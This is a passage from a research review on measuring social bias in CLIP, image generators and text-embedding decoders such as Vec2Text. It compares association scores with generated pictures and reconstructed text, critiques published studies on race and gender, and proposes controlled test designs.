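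Apart from G, this search is almost the same as the one Kazemi and colleagues used for inversion. Inversion can produce any image, but VQGAN-CLIP is largely limited to the kinds of images G can generate. If G's training data included few dark-skinned faces, G may generate them badly or rarely, regardless of CLIP's embeddings.

The search can start from random values, which produces a new picture, or from a photograph, which it then edits. Starting from a photograph is convenient for a bias test because the researcher can compare the same person before and after the edit.

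### Image GPT and the unfinished portraits

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, made an earlier comparison without a separate generator. They studied Image GPT, whose inner layers provide embeddings and which can also complete a picture when given only the top part. The model learned to predict the next pixel of a picture from the pixels before it, using ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs without captions or labels.

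For the association tests, Steed and Caliskan applied the WEAT formula to pictures instead of words. Image GPT associated men with careers and women with family (d = 0.62), and men with science and women with the liberal arts (d = 0.44). They also took artificial portraits of five women and five men, cropped them below the neck and had the model complete each one eight times. Of the 40 completions for women, 21 showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for men, 3 showed a shirtless man or a low-cut top, and 17 showed a suit or other career clothing.

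The suits are consistent with the career score, but Steed and Caliskan don't report how many of the women's pictures show career clothing, so the comparison is incomplete. They also did not run an association test for revealing clothing, which was the most striking difference in the pictures. They describe the completions as a qualitative case study, and five faces per gender are too few to support much more.

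The result of an association test can depend on which layer's embeddings are tested. The scores above come from the 20th of the model's 48 layers, which is especially good for recognising objects. Steed and Caliskan repeated the tests on the final layer, which predicts the pixels. The career score fell to 0.04, and only two of 15 tests were significant at their lenient threshold of p < 0.1, about as many as chance would produce. An auditor who tested only the final layer would have found almost no bias, although the pictures it produced were clearly skewed. This mistake is less likely with CLIP, because search, classification and steering all use the same final embeddings.

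### Who counts as American

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested for a bias that psychologists had already found in people, the implicit association of being American with being White. They compared CLIP with SLIP, a variant trained on 15 million image-text pairs, and BLIP, which can also caption images and answer questions about them. They used 597 neutral portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which shows people who were recruited in the United States and reported their own race or ethnicity.

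One association test compared the portraits with eight "we" words, such as "our" and "us", and eight "they" words, such as "their" and "others". White faces were closer to the "we" words than Asian faces were in all three models, with effect sizes of 0.46 in CLIP, 0.51 in BLIP and 0.64 in SLIP. Two single-category tests used captions about someone who is patriotic and someone who is an immigrant to America.

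Wolfe and Caliskan then asked BLIP whether each person was American. For the generative probe, they gave VQGAN-CLIP each portrait as a starting picture and "an American person" as the prompt. They measured the average brightness of a small square of forehead as the model changed the picture. In the portraits of Black people, the brightness rose from about 135 to 182 within 80 steps, or 35 percent.

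The effect sizes in the table compare each group with White people. A positive effect size for "we" words or patriotism, or a negative one for immigration, means White faces are closer to the American side of the test.

| Measure | Asian | Black | Latina/o | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, "we" words (d) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 | – |
| BLIP, patriotic (d) | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 | – |
| BLIP, immigrant (d) | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 | – |
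| BLIP answers "American" | 2.8% | 68.5% | 61.1% | 96.7% |
| CLIP, "we" words (d) | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| CLIP, patriotic (d) | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 | – |
| CLIP, immigrant (d) | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 | – |
| Rise in forehead brightness with CLIP | 13% | 35% | 20.4% | 15.7% |

Nearly all the association scores agree in direction with BLIP's answers, but they poorly predict which group BLIP excludes most. BLIP called only 3 percent of Asian people American, yet its immigrant score is weaker for Asian faces than for Black or Latina/o ones, and its "we" score is higher for Latina/o faces than for Asian ones. Only the patriotism test puts Asian faces furthest from White ones, and even its scores of 0.56 and 0.32 would not lead a reader to expect rates of 3 and 68 percent.

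The ranking of the groups is much the same in BLIP's captions as in its answers. Depending on the randomness setting, the captions mentioned race for up to 37 percent of Asian people and 18 percent of Black people, but never for White people. They never used the phrase "Asian American", but "African American" appeared in 93 percent of the captions that mentioned a Black person's race.

In CLIP, the "we" words were as close to Black faces as to White ones, yet Black faces brightened the most. Asian faces brightened the least, even less than White faces, despite their large immigrant score. The patriotism scores match the brightness results better, although Latina/o faces rank ahead of Black ones. With three or four groups and three tests to choose from, some partial match is to be expected.

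Could these models simply reflect the fact that most Americans are White? Wolfe and Caliskan argue against this, and BLIP's answers give them a good argument. Asked which state each person lives in, BLIP placed more than 90 percent of Latina/o people in California or New York, although it called only 61 percent of them American. So its answers about being American don't just track where it places people. (For Asian people, BLIP's most common answer to the question about states was "China".)

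Another of their arguments is weaker. When CLIP ranked the portraits by similarity to captions about living in each state, White people were under-represented compared with the census. But the pool contained equal numbers from the four groups, so even a random ranking would have returned only 25 percent White people.

The comparison between methods is also less direct than it looks, because the association scores for BLIP come from one trained version of the model and the answers and captions come from others. Further training can weaken the link to the original embeddings. In an experiment that Ramos and colleagues ran with a language model, the embedding spaces converged regardless of which CLIP the training started from.

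### What else could brighten a face

Wolfe and Caliskan report no control prompt for the generation test, so we can't know how much the same faces would have brightened with "a person" or a prompt unrelated to people. They did try "an American person" without a starting portrait, but gave this up because the generator often drew flags, bald eagles or the word "American". Any person who did appear was White and usually blonde, though Wolfe and Caliskan decline to draw a quantitative conclusion from these early trials.

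The generator could also explain the lighter skin. Wolfe and Caliskan used a VQGAN trained on paintings from WikiArt, because versions meant for more photographic faces often left out the eyes or nose. A generator trained mostly on pale painted faces might lighten any portrait it redraws. *Studying Bias in GANs* describes a similar problem with AI Gahaku, an app that turns users' photographs into Renaissance-style paintings. The app often turned people of colour into white people, even though users had not asked for an American.

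Photographs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) found that common image datasets are skewed towards light, reddish skin and generators trained on them reproduce a similar skew. It recommends measuring skin colour by perceived lightness and hue together. Raw brightness, by contrast, also varies with the lighting.

Percentage changes are also hard to compare across groups, because the groups start at different brightness levels. If every prompt moved every forehead halfway towards a brightness of 230, a forehead that started at 135 would brighten by 35 percent, and one that started at 185 by only 12 percent. These numbers are invented, apart from the starting value of 135, but they show that darker faces can brighten most even when the prompt has nothing to do with race.

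The timing also makes the figures hard to interpret. Black and Asian faces became darker during the first ten steps, and brightness peaked around step 80. After step 100, a flag or long blonde hair often covered the measured part of the forehead. The group percentages are for peak brightness, which can't be lower than the starting value, so an increase for every group is less informative than it seems.

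Recent portrait editors, which work differently from VQGAN-CLIP, show a similar pattern that is not tied to nationality. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62 to 71 percent of edited portraits, depending on the editor. The shift appeared in every category of prompt and affected 72 to 75 percent of Indian and Black portraits, 54 percent of East Asian ones and 44 percent of White ones. This makes it more plausible that Wolfe and Caliskan's ranking of the groups reflects skin tone in the original portraits rather than how strongly CLIP associates each group with being American.

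*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that the models made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men. That result is more relevant here than the paper's finding of little or no skin-tone bias in how well most models carried out most kinds of edit.

### Separating CLIP from the generator

The simplest control is to edit the same portraits with the same VQGAN and a second prompt, and subtract:

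effect of "American" = brightening with "an American person" − brightening with "a person"

Any drift that the generator produces regardless of the prompt appears in both terms and cancels out. If Black faces brightened by 35 percent with "an American person" and by 30 percent with "a person", only 5 points could be due to the word "American". But CLIP may associate "a person" with White people, and subtracting would then hide part of its bias, so a third prompt that doesn't mention people, such as "a photograph", would also be needed. A prompt that ought to darken the skin, such as "a Nigerian person", would help check that the generator can do so.

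*New Job, New Gender?* (2024) uses a design suited to such comparisons. It gives six image generation models photographs of people with text prompts, then compares each edited picture with the original. Researchers can therefore edit the same photograph with both a neutral prompt and the prompt under test.

*StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to adapt a face generator to a text description. The adapted generator produced mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse". An overall skew toward one gender in the generator could not explain both results, so the comparison can be informative even without a neutral prompt. The paper mentions such results as a risk of the method but gives no counts, so it provides little evidence about the size of the bias.

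Sometimes the generated images show the opposite of the bias that the generator's training data would produce. *Generative Visual Prompt* (2022) steered a face generator with CLIP and the description "a photo of a person without makeup", and got more women than men. Men are less likely than women to wear makeup in the generator's training pictures, so those pictures alone should have led to more men. The study attributes the result to CLIP's captions, since people are more likely to mention the absence of makeup when the person is a woman. A strong association in CLIP can therefore come from what people find worth mentioning, even when the opposite is true of the world.

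Subtracting a control prompt doesn't remove all of the generator's influence, because the generator and the prompt can interact. Suppose VQGAN learned to draw flags and uniforms from paintings in which most faces were pale. A search for American symbols could then also produce pale skin, even if CLIP's embeddings didn't link "American" to skin colour. To rule this out, a researcher would have to repeat the experiment with different generators. Crowson and colleagues' method makes this easy, and other researchers have already replaced both VQGAN and CLIP with other models. If "American" lightened faces more than "a person" did with several unrelated generators, CLIP would be the likely cause.

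Replacing CLIP while keeping VQGAN would test whether association scores predict the generated images. SLIP is a good candidate because the difference between its association scores for White and Black faces is much larger than CLIP's, both for "we" words (0.49 against −0.01) and for patriotism (1.23 against 0.52). If those scores predict the images, a search guided by SLIP should lighten Black faces more than one guided by CLIP.

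### Emotion, clothing and occupation in nine models

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested more models, eight CLIP models from OpenAI and one open version. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women pictured as sexual objects. The team looked for a similar pattern in the models using standardised photographs of ten white women, each posing in a black shirt and in a bra, with angry, sad, happy and neutral expressions.

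The association test compared phrases such as "angry woman" with the same phrases without the emotion. A positive score means the emotion phrases lie closer to the fully clothed photographs. For clearly visible anger, scores ranged from 0.26 to 1.37 and were significant in seven models. Sadness scores were significant in five. Happiness gave mixed results, with a significant score of 1.26 in the open model and −1.08 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

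Wolfe and colleagues also examined an outcome that users might see, the output of a captioning program based on another OpenAI model, ViT-B/32. The program finds the words and word pairs nearest to a photograph in CLIP's embeddings, and a language model turns them into 1,000 captions, which CLIP ranks. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partially clothed. Because CLIP's similarities both supply the words and rank the captions, some agreement with the association test is built in, as it is for retrieval.

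Even so, the two measures don't match closely. The caption gap appeared for all three emotions, but ViT-B/32's association scores for happiness were only about 0.2 and not significant. The three emotions also aren't independent checks, because eight of the 12 words that counted as anger, including "frown" and "serious", also counted as sadness.

It is also unclear what the gap means. Heat maps showed that the face alone most affected CLIP's similarity scores when the women were clothed, and the face and chest did when they were not. This fits the account from psychology, but any conspicuous feature might draw a caption away from a person's expression. Photographs of the same women in unusual hats would help distinguish these explanations. Comparable photographs of men would show whether the effect is specific to women, but Wolfe and colleagues note that no such collection exists.

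They also measured how closely photographs of men and women at work matched sexual phrases and words for their occupations. The photographs of women were closer to the sexual phrases than those of men, with significant scores in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. As with other two-sided tests, a high score could come mainly from a weaker link between women and the occupation.

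In the generation tests, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which also relies on CLIP, both produced sexualised output far more often for female prompts than for male ones. The male prompts are a partial control. They rule out a generator that sexualises everyone equally, but not one that learned to depict men and women differently. The second possibility is realistic because the VQGAN in this test was trained on ImageNet, and Image GPT, which was trained only on ImageNet, showed a gender difference in clothing without CLIP.

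### Agreement on a handful of concepts

The evidence indicates that the two methods find bias in the same direction for a few broad stereotypes. The researchers chose these stereotypes because they expected bias based on psychology, so the results don't show how the methods compare on concepts where nobody strongly expects a bias. The two methods also don't always cover the same concepts. Wolfe and colleagues' association tests were about emotions and occupations, but their generation prompts mentioned neither.

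None of these studies reports a correlation between association scores and generated pictures across many concepts or models. Much of the material needed to test for a correlation in captions already exists. The nine models have very different anger scores, with ViT-L/14 lowest and the open model highest, but Wolfe and colleagues generated captions only with ViT-B/32, which scored 1.09. Running the captioning program with the other eight models would show whether models with higher scores also leave out more emotion words. If ViT-L/14 left out as many as the open model, the association score would be a poor predictor of these omissions, even though the program relies directly on CLIP's similarities.

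## Reconstructing text from embeddings as a possible bias test

Association tests already exist for text embedding models, such as the comparison of professions with gendered words in *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024). The matching generative probe would use a decoder to turn the models' vectors back into sentences. Researchers developed these decoders to study privacy, because companies often store documents as vectors on the assumption that nobody can read them. The best decoders are now so accurate that they are awkward to use as a bias test.

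### How Vec2Text recovers a sentence

In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) used a language model to reconstruct sentences from their vectors in one pass. The method recovered 49 to 60 percent of the words in chat dialogues embedded with five encoders.

Vec2Text, the method of Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, adds feedback from the encoder. Given a target vector e and an encoder E, it looks for the text x that makes cos(E(x), e) as large as possible:

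1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors writes a first guess from e.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
3. A second language model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

For a Wikipedia sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to that of the original sentence. By the fourth round, the guess matched the original exactly.

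In its most thorough form, Vec2Text tries several corrections in each round and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. With GTR-base, an open encoder, this recovered 92 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). Before correction, none of the guesses was exactly right. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the method recovered 60.9 percent of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8 percent of those of about 81.

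Two further experiments by Morris and colleagues matter for a bias test. When they replaced the first guess with random tokens, the share of exact recoveries after 20 rounds hardly changed (50.0 percent against 51.6), so the result depends little on where the search starts. But a version trained without feedback from re-embedding its guesses recovered only 4.2 percent of passages after 50 rounds, compared with 52 percent with feedback.

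### Replication, commercial models and diffusion

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) reran the released models and got 94 percent where the original result was 92, and 8.1 percent where it was 8.0. They couldn't check the 60.9 percent result because that model was never public. When they gave the 32-token passages to the model for longer texts instead, it recovered 4.8 percent of them. The decoders generally did best on texts of the length they had seen in training. Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were often worse than in the original paper. For example, the BLEU score on a biomedical collection, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, was 8.6 instead of 22.8.

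Small changes to a vector can spoil the reconstruction. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the vectors, which reduced search quality by about 2 percent and BLEU by 87 percent. Seputis and Langerak found that rounding the numbers to eight bits cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection and left search quality unchanged.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text decoders for two commercial models and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For Mistral's mistral-embed, the figures were 31.6 and 18.5 percent. GTR-base came last, with 14.8 and 11.1 percent. These results aren't comparable with the original 92 percent for GTR-base, because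 Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed only five corrections and one candidate per round. They also had no baseline with shuffled vectors. Some of the health questions follow stock patterns, and a decoder could get part of such a question right from the pattern alone.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a newer kind of decoder that uses diffusion. It starts with a row of blanks and fills in all positions together over a few passes, guided by the vector. It got 76 to 81 percent of tokens right for three recent encoders, but the test texts came from its training data. Its best rate of exact recovery was 13.1 percent. A language model with no access to the vector wrote fluent text but got 2.1 percent of the tokens right. According to Xiao, the diffusion decoder does worse than Vec2Text partly because it never checks whether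 its text has the right embedding.

### Why accuracy gets in the way

Suppose an encoder places "The nurse finished the report" much closer to sentences about women than to sentences about men. A decoder trained on that encoder learns which vectors belong to which sentences, skew included, and returns "The nurse finished the report". A decoder trained on an encoder without the skew returns the same sentence. For any encoder E with a perfect decoder D,

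D(E(x)) = x

so the output is the same however biased E is. A researcher who counted gendered pronouns in the reconstructions would find none for either encoder.

A sentence about a student can leave the student's gender open. Inverting CLIP doesn't run into this problem, because a picture of a student usually has to show someone who looks like a man or a woman.

Li, Xu and Song point out that a perfect decoder can't exist. Encoders usually pool the vectors of all the tokens into one, so different sentences can end up with the same vector. But in practice, Morris and colleagues found no sign that such collisions limited their results.

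This leaves two places to look for bias. One is reconstruction errors, such as a decoder adding "she" to a sentence about a nurse. The other is vectors that match no written text, such as the average of many sentences, a point between two sentences, or a vector with some information removed.

### Biographies with the gender removed

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a published audit, and it uses vectors of the last kind. The researchers embedded short web biographies with GTR-base, removed gender from the vectors with a method called LEACE, and decoded them with their own version of Vec2Text. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that a linear classifier can't predict gender from them any better than by always guessing the more common gender. Human annotators then judged the gender of the person described, and each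 row of the table covers 100 judgements.

| Biography of | Text | Male | Female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | Original | 11 | 85 | 4 |
| A woman | Decoded after removal | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| A man | Original | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| A man | Decoded after removal | 64 | 32 | 4 |

About two-thirds of the decoded texts described men, regardless of the gender in the original biography. Very few left the gender unclear, so the decoder nearly always supplied a gender after LEACE had removed it. This appears to closely resemble the male default that Kazemi and colleagues found when they inverted CLIP.

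The source of the default is unclear. Avitan and colleagues trained the decoder first on Wikipedia passages and then on biographies, which usually contain pronouns. Men were the subjects of 52 percent of the short biographies they analysed. A decoder that picks the more likely word each time can turn a slight majority in its training text into a large one in its output. The annotators also didn't label biographies decoded without the removal step, which would have shown how often decoding alone changes the gender. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of their changes from the decoder's errors.

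They also tried switching gender instead of removing it, which produced changes that a word list might have missed. In one example, a male doctor certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became, in the reconstructed text, a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. In other biographies of doctors, "Dr." often became "Ms". But the switching method makes the vectors of men's biographies resemble those of women's biographies as a group. If nurses are more common among the women in the collection than among the men, the method moves a doctor's vector towards nursing as well as towards women. The new job could then come from the collection and not from GTR-base.

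*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) used a similar method on single words, switching the gender in GloVe vectors and finding the real word nearest to each altered vector. It reports only examples chosen for their obvious gender, so it doesn't show how often the results were stereotyped.

### Translation through a single vector

Translation would be a natural setting for this kind of test. Encoders such as LASER and LaBSE give a sentence and its translation similar fixed-size vectors. A decoder translating from such a vector would often have to choose a gendered form when the source sentence doesn't specify gender.

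*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) compared the vectors of English sentences with those of their masculine and feminine translations. In many languages, the feminine translation was further from the English. With LaBSE, the two translations' distances from the English differed significantly in 20 languages, with average differences of up to 0.09. Because the study measures distances, it is closer to an association test than to a generative probe. Nobody seems to have decoded such vectors into text and counted the genders in the output.

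This kind of counting has an older precedent. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) took sentences of the form "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns, such as Hungarian, and counted the pronouns in Google Translate's English translations. But they tested a complete translation system, so a skew in its output could come from any part of the system.

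### Counting inserted pronouns

The following design is an inference from how Vec2Text works, and no published study appears to have run it.

1. For each occupation, write 50 sentences that don't mention gender, at the length the decoder handles best. A decoder trained on 32-token passages may pad out a shorter sentence, and any pronouns in the padding would tell the researcher little about the encoder.
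2. Embed the sentences, then degrade the vectors by adding noise or averaging. The average of 25 sentences about nurses loses most of what the sentences don't have in common and keeps the occupation, along with whatever the encoder associates with it. Drawing a different 25 each time gives many averages.
3. Decode the vectors and keep the outputs that use "he" or "she" for the worker.
4. Calculate the share of "she" for each occupation.

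A simple program can do most of the counting, although someone should check that each pronoun refers to the right person. The test therefore does not need a judge classifier, which was a weak point of the CLIP experiment.

A simplified case shows what the share would measure. Suppose the decoder chooses between just two versions of a sentence, one with "she" and one with "he", and always picks the more probable. If all the embeddings have length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then

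share of "she" = Φ[ (g + σ²p) / (σD) ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and larger values into larger shares. The encoder contributes g, the neutral sentence's similarity to the "she" version minus its similarity to the "he" version. The decoder contributes p, the log odds of "she" against "he" in its training text for sentences of this kind. D is the distance between the two versions' vectors.

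For example, an encoder might lean slightly towards "she" (g = 0.001), while the decoder's training text has three times as many "he" sentences as "she" sentences (p = −1.1). With D = 0.32, 61 percent of the outputs use "she" when the noise σ is 0.01, but only 46 percent do when σ is 0.05. The encoder is the same in both cases, but at the higher noise level the decoder's preference for "he" outweighs the encoder's lean towards "she".

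If the noise is too low, a good decoder returns the original neutral sentence, which has no pronouns to count. For an embedding of 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 leaves a similarity of about 0.96 to the original, and noise of 0.05 leaves about 0.59. At 0.01, the original sentence will often still be the best match. Real decoders make more mistakes than this idealised one, so a usable middle range may exist, but researchers would have to find it by experiment.

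The formula also shows that g is the difference between two cosine similarities, which an association test could measure directly. If the probe worked well, its results should therefore match those of an association test on the same sentences, almost by construction.

The midpoint between two sentence embeddings is useful for checking the decoder but a poor test of the encoder. The midpoint between "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" is equally similar to both when their vectors have the same length, so g is zero. The pronoun in the reconstructed text then reflects the decoder's preference.

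### The decoder's own bias

The decoder is a language model, and it may have learned from its training text that "nurse" usually goes with "she". If so, it would produce "she" even from a vector that encoded the occupation and nothing about gender.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found this kind of problem in methods that use one language model to describe the internal vectors of another. They trained a model on facts about invented people whose countries and tastes matched what their names might suggest. One method then named the right country for 72 percent of the people. When they instead trained a model on shuffled facts, so that the names no longer gave a clue, the figure fell to 3 percent. The describing model had apparently been guessing from stereotypes about the names.

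Decoders can also favor one gender regardless of the input. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied systems that translate speech into text and measured the decoder's gender preference without information from the encoder. In some systems, the average preference for masculine forms was between 0.58 and 0.71, where 0.5 is neutral, even for words that the full system had translated using feminine forms.

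The pronoun count would need at least three controls. The table gives invented results for "nurse".

| Decoder | Vectors | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nurse sentences | 80% |
| Ordinary | Nurse sentences from another encoder | 77% |
| Ordinary | Noise with no occupation | 30% |
| Trained on gender-balanced text | Nurse sentences | 58% |

With these numbers, the decoder writes "he" more often when it is given noise instead of an occupation, so a general preference for "she" doesn't explain the 80 percent. But this control can't detect whether the decoder itself associates nurses with women.

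The second encoder gives almost the same result as the first. This suggests that the bias comes from the decoder, although two encoders trained on similar web text could also share a bias. The control is hard to run because a decoder normally can't reconstruct text from another encoder's vectors. When Li and colleagues trained or fitted a translation step between two unrelated models, accuracy never rose above 20 percent. It would be more practical to train a second decoder of the same design, on the same text, for the other encoder.

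The balanced decoder is the most informative control. Its training text contains every sentence with a pronoun twice, once with "he" and once with "she", so it should not learn to prefer either for nurses. The remaining 8 points above parity are the best estimate of what the encoder contributes. Morris and colleagues started from a language model already trained on other text, which could reintroduce the associations that balancing removes. Li, Xu and Song trained their decoder from random weights, and a bias test should probably use a decoder trained the same way.

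A researcher could also check whether the test detects a known bias by training an encoder on text in which most nurses are men and most mechanics are women, then fitting a balanced decoder to it. If the pronouns in the reconstructed text didn't follow this reversed pattern, a null result for an ordinary encoder would be weak evidence that it is unbiased.

Vec2Text is a better choice for this test than a diffusion decoder because its feedback lets the encoder influence the final text. When it compares candidates, it keeps a version with "she" only if that version's embedding is close enough to the target. However, the decoder still has to propose versions with both pronouns. A researcher could ensure that both are compared by swapping the pronoun in each output, embedding both versions and checking which is closer to the target. This would remove most of the decoder's influence over the choice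 of pronoun, but it would also turn the last step into an association test. Decoding would still be useful for suggesting what to test, such as whether an encoder associates female doctors with nursing qualifications.

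## From CLIP to image generators: which measures predict who is depicted

Photograph search with CLIP uses the same similarities as an association test, so agreement between the two is partly built in. Image generators are a harder test of whether association scores predict who is depicted, because CLIP is only part of the system. Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt once with CLIP's text encoder, and a separate network, trained on its own set of images, generates the picture.

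CLIP's associations and Stable Diffusion's pictures both closely follow the gender mix of web data, but researchers have rarely compared the two directly. The few direct comparisons suggest a modest link. Generators with identical text encoders also differ in bias, which a score computed from the encoder alone can't measure.

### What Stable Diffusion takes from CLIP

Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) describes the version built on OpenAI's ViT-L/14. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each token. A network called a U-Net then processes a compressed picture 50 times, removing some noise each time. The U-Net uses the prompt's vectors through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture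 draw on the words most relevant to it. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

An association test that compares captions with photographs measures something slightly different from what the generator uses. The test involves CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion omits, and it reduces each caption to a single vector, whereas Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives one vector per token.

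Braunstein and colleagues investigated where the meaning in a generated picture comes from, using 1,000 object nouns that people had rated on 229 attributes, such as how dangerous the object is. They trained simple linear models to predict the ratings from Stable Diffusion's internal vectors at each stage. Predictions were best from the last layers of CLIP, and related attributes became harder to tell apart during noise removal. The team concluded that CLIP supplies the meaning and the rest of the system acts as a visual decoder. That makes CLIP a plausible source of bias, but a prompt such as "bear" doesn't require the generator to choose anyone's gender.

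*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared gender-neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions. The neutral prompts were closer to the masculine ones in the text embeddings, during noise removal and in the finished pictures. This held for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, and for versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use OpenCLIP's ViT-H. The study concludes that the bias originates in the text embedding, but the evidence for this is weak, because a U-Net trained mostly on pictures of men might draw men even from a neutral embedding.

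Comparisons between occupations are more informative, since a general lean towards men can't explain why some occupations lean further than others. *T2IAT* (2023) compared association scores for prompts with scores for the pictures Stable Diffusion generated from them. The pictures of elementary school teachers, librarians, announcers and chemists leaned towards women. But in a table of CLIP text similarities in *Bias Begets Bias*, "teacher", "librarian" and "chemist" are closer to their male versions than their female ones.

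The results for teachers and librarians may not really conflict. Nine of the 12 occupations in the table lean male, and these two do so only slightly, so their ranking fits the pictures even though the direction of their lean doesn't. "Chemist" is harder to explain because it has the second-strongest male lean of the 12. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP.

### When close embeddings force similar pictures

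*Bias Begets Bias*, by Sahil Kuchlous, Marvin Li and Jeffrey Wang, also contains a theorem that skewed prompt embeddings lead to skewed pictures. The theorem treats a generator as giving each prompt a probability distribution over pictures. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no pictures in common.

Suppose at least a share v of the pictures for "nurse" should show women and at least v should show men. Under the theorem, the generator is balanced if the distribution of pictures for "nurse" is within 1 − v of the distributions for both "female nurse" and "male nurse". This definition needs no classifier to judge the pictures, because the generator's own pictures for the gendered prompts serve as the reference.

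The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Moving the prompt embedding by a distance δ changes the U-Net's output by at most L × δ, for some constant L.
- The pictures for "male nurse" and "female nurse" hardly overlap, so their TV is at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than half of v.

Now suppose that the embedding of "nurse" is within ε/(L√T) of the embedding of "female nurse", where T is the length of the noise-removal process. The proof has four steps:

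1. By the first assumption, the U-Net's outputs for the two prompts never differ by more than ε/√T.
2. Girsanov's theorem, a result about random processes, adds up the squared differences over the whole process. It shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most T × (ε/√T)² = ε².
3. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a TV of at most √(ε²/2), which is less than ε. The pictures for "nurse" are therefore almost the same as those for "female nurse".
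4. Since "female nurse" is at least 1 − ε from "male nurse", "nurse" must be at least 1 − 2ε from it. This exceeds 1 − v, so the generator isn't balanced.

The theorem requires "nurse" to almost coincide with "female nurse". It is not enough for "nurse" to be nearer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". Kuchlous, Li and Wang call the condition extremely strong, and their assumptions make it possible to estimate how strong. L can't be very small, because the generator has to draw clearly different pictures for "male nurse" and "female nurse". If D is the distance between those two embeddings, the first three steps give 1 − ε ≤ L × D × √(T/2). Combining this with the theorem's condition removes the unknown L and T:

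distance from "nurse" to "female nurse" ≤ ε × D / [√2 × (1 − ε)]

If the aim is equal shares, v is 0.5 and ε must be below 0.25, so the distance must be less than about 0.24 × D.

The similarities in the paper's table are 0.973 between "nurse" and "female nurse" and 0.951 between "nurse" and "male nurse". For vectors of length 1, these correspond to distances of 0.23 and 0.31. D can't exceed their sum, so the theorem would need a distance below 0.13, and the actual distance is almost twice that. None of the 12 occupations in the table meets the condition. (The calculation uses CLIP's single vector for each prompt, and the vectors for separate tokens could give a different result.)

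The theorem shows that an extreme bias in the embeddings would necessarily skew the pictures, but it doesn't cover biases of the size found in CLIP. It also doesn't show that equal distances would produce balanced pictures. The paper's claim that a balanced generator requires an unbiased embedding is stronger than its proof supports.

### Balanced pictures and biased embeddings

The theorem leaves open whether ordinary embedding bias affects the pictures. This is hard to test with public generators because their training pictures are also skewed. Kuchlous, Li and Wang therefore trained their own small generator on 36,000 pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among the nurses, the philosophers and the people with no stated occupation. They made the training pictures with Stable Diffusion and gave everyone white skin and black hair, so that gender would be the main difference within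 each group.

The prompt embeddings came from word2vec vectors trained on news text, not from CLIP. In these vectors, "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". The team labelled each training picture with separate words, such as "woman", "nurse" and "person", so "nurse" appeared equally often with men and with women in training. Any difference between the occupations would then have to come from the vectors or from chance.

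The team generated 170 small pictures for each word. Two reviewers discarded those with poor quality, unclear gender or the wrong occupation, and agreed on labels for the rest.

| Prompt | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Usable pictures | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 44.6% |

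(The paper's results table mentions 200 pictures per prompt, but the percentages match the smaller numbers exactly, with 65, 70 and 58 women.)

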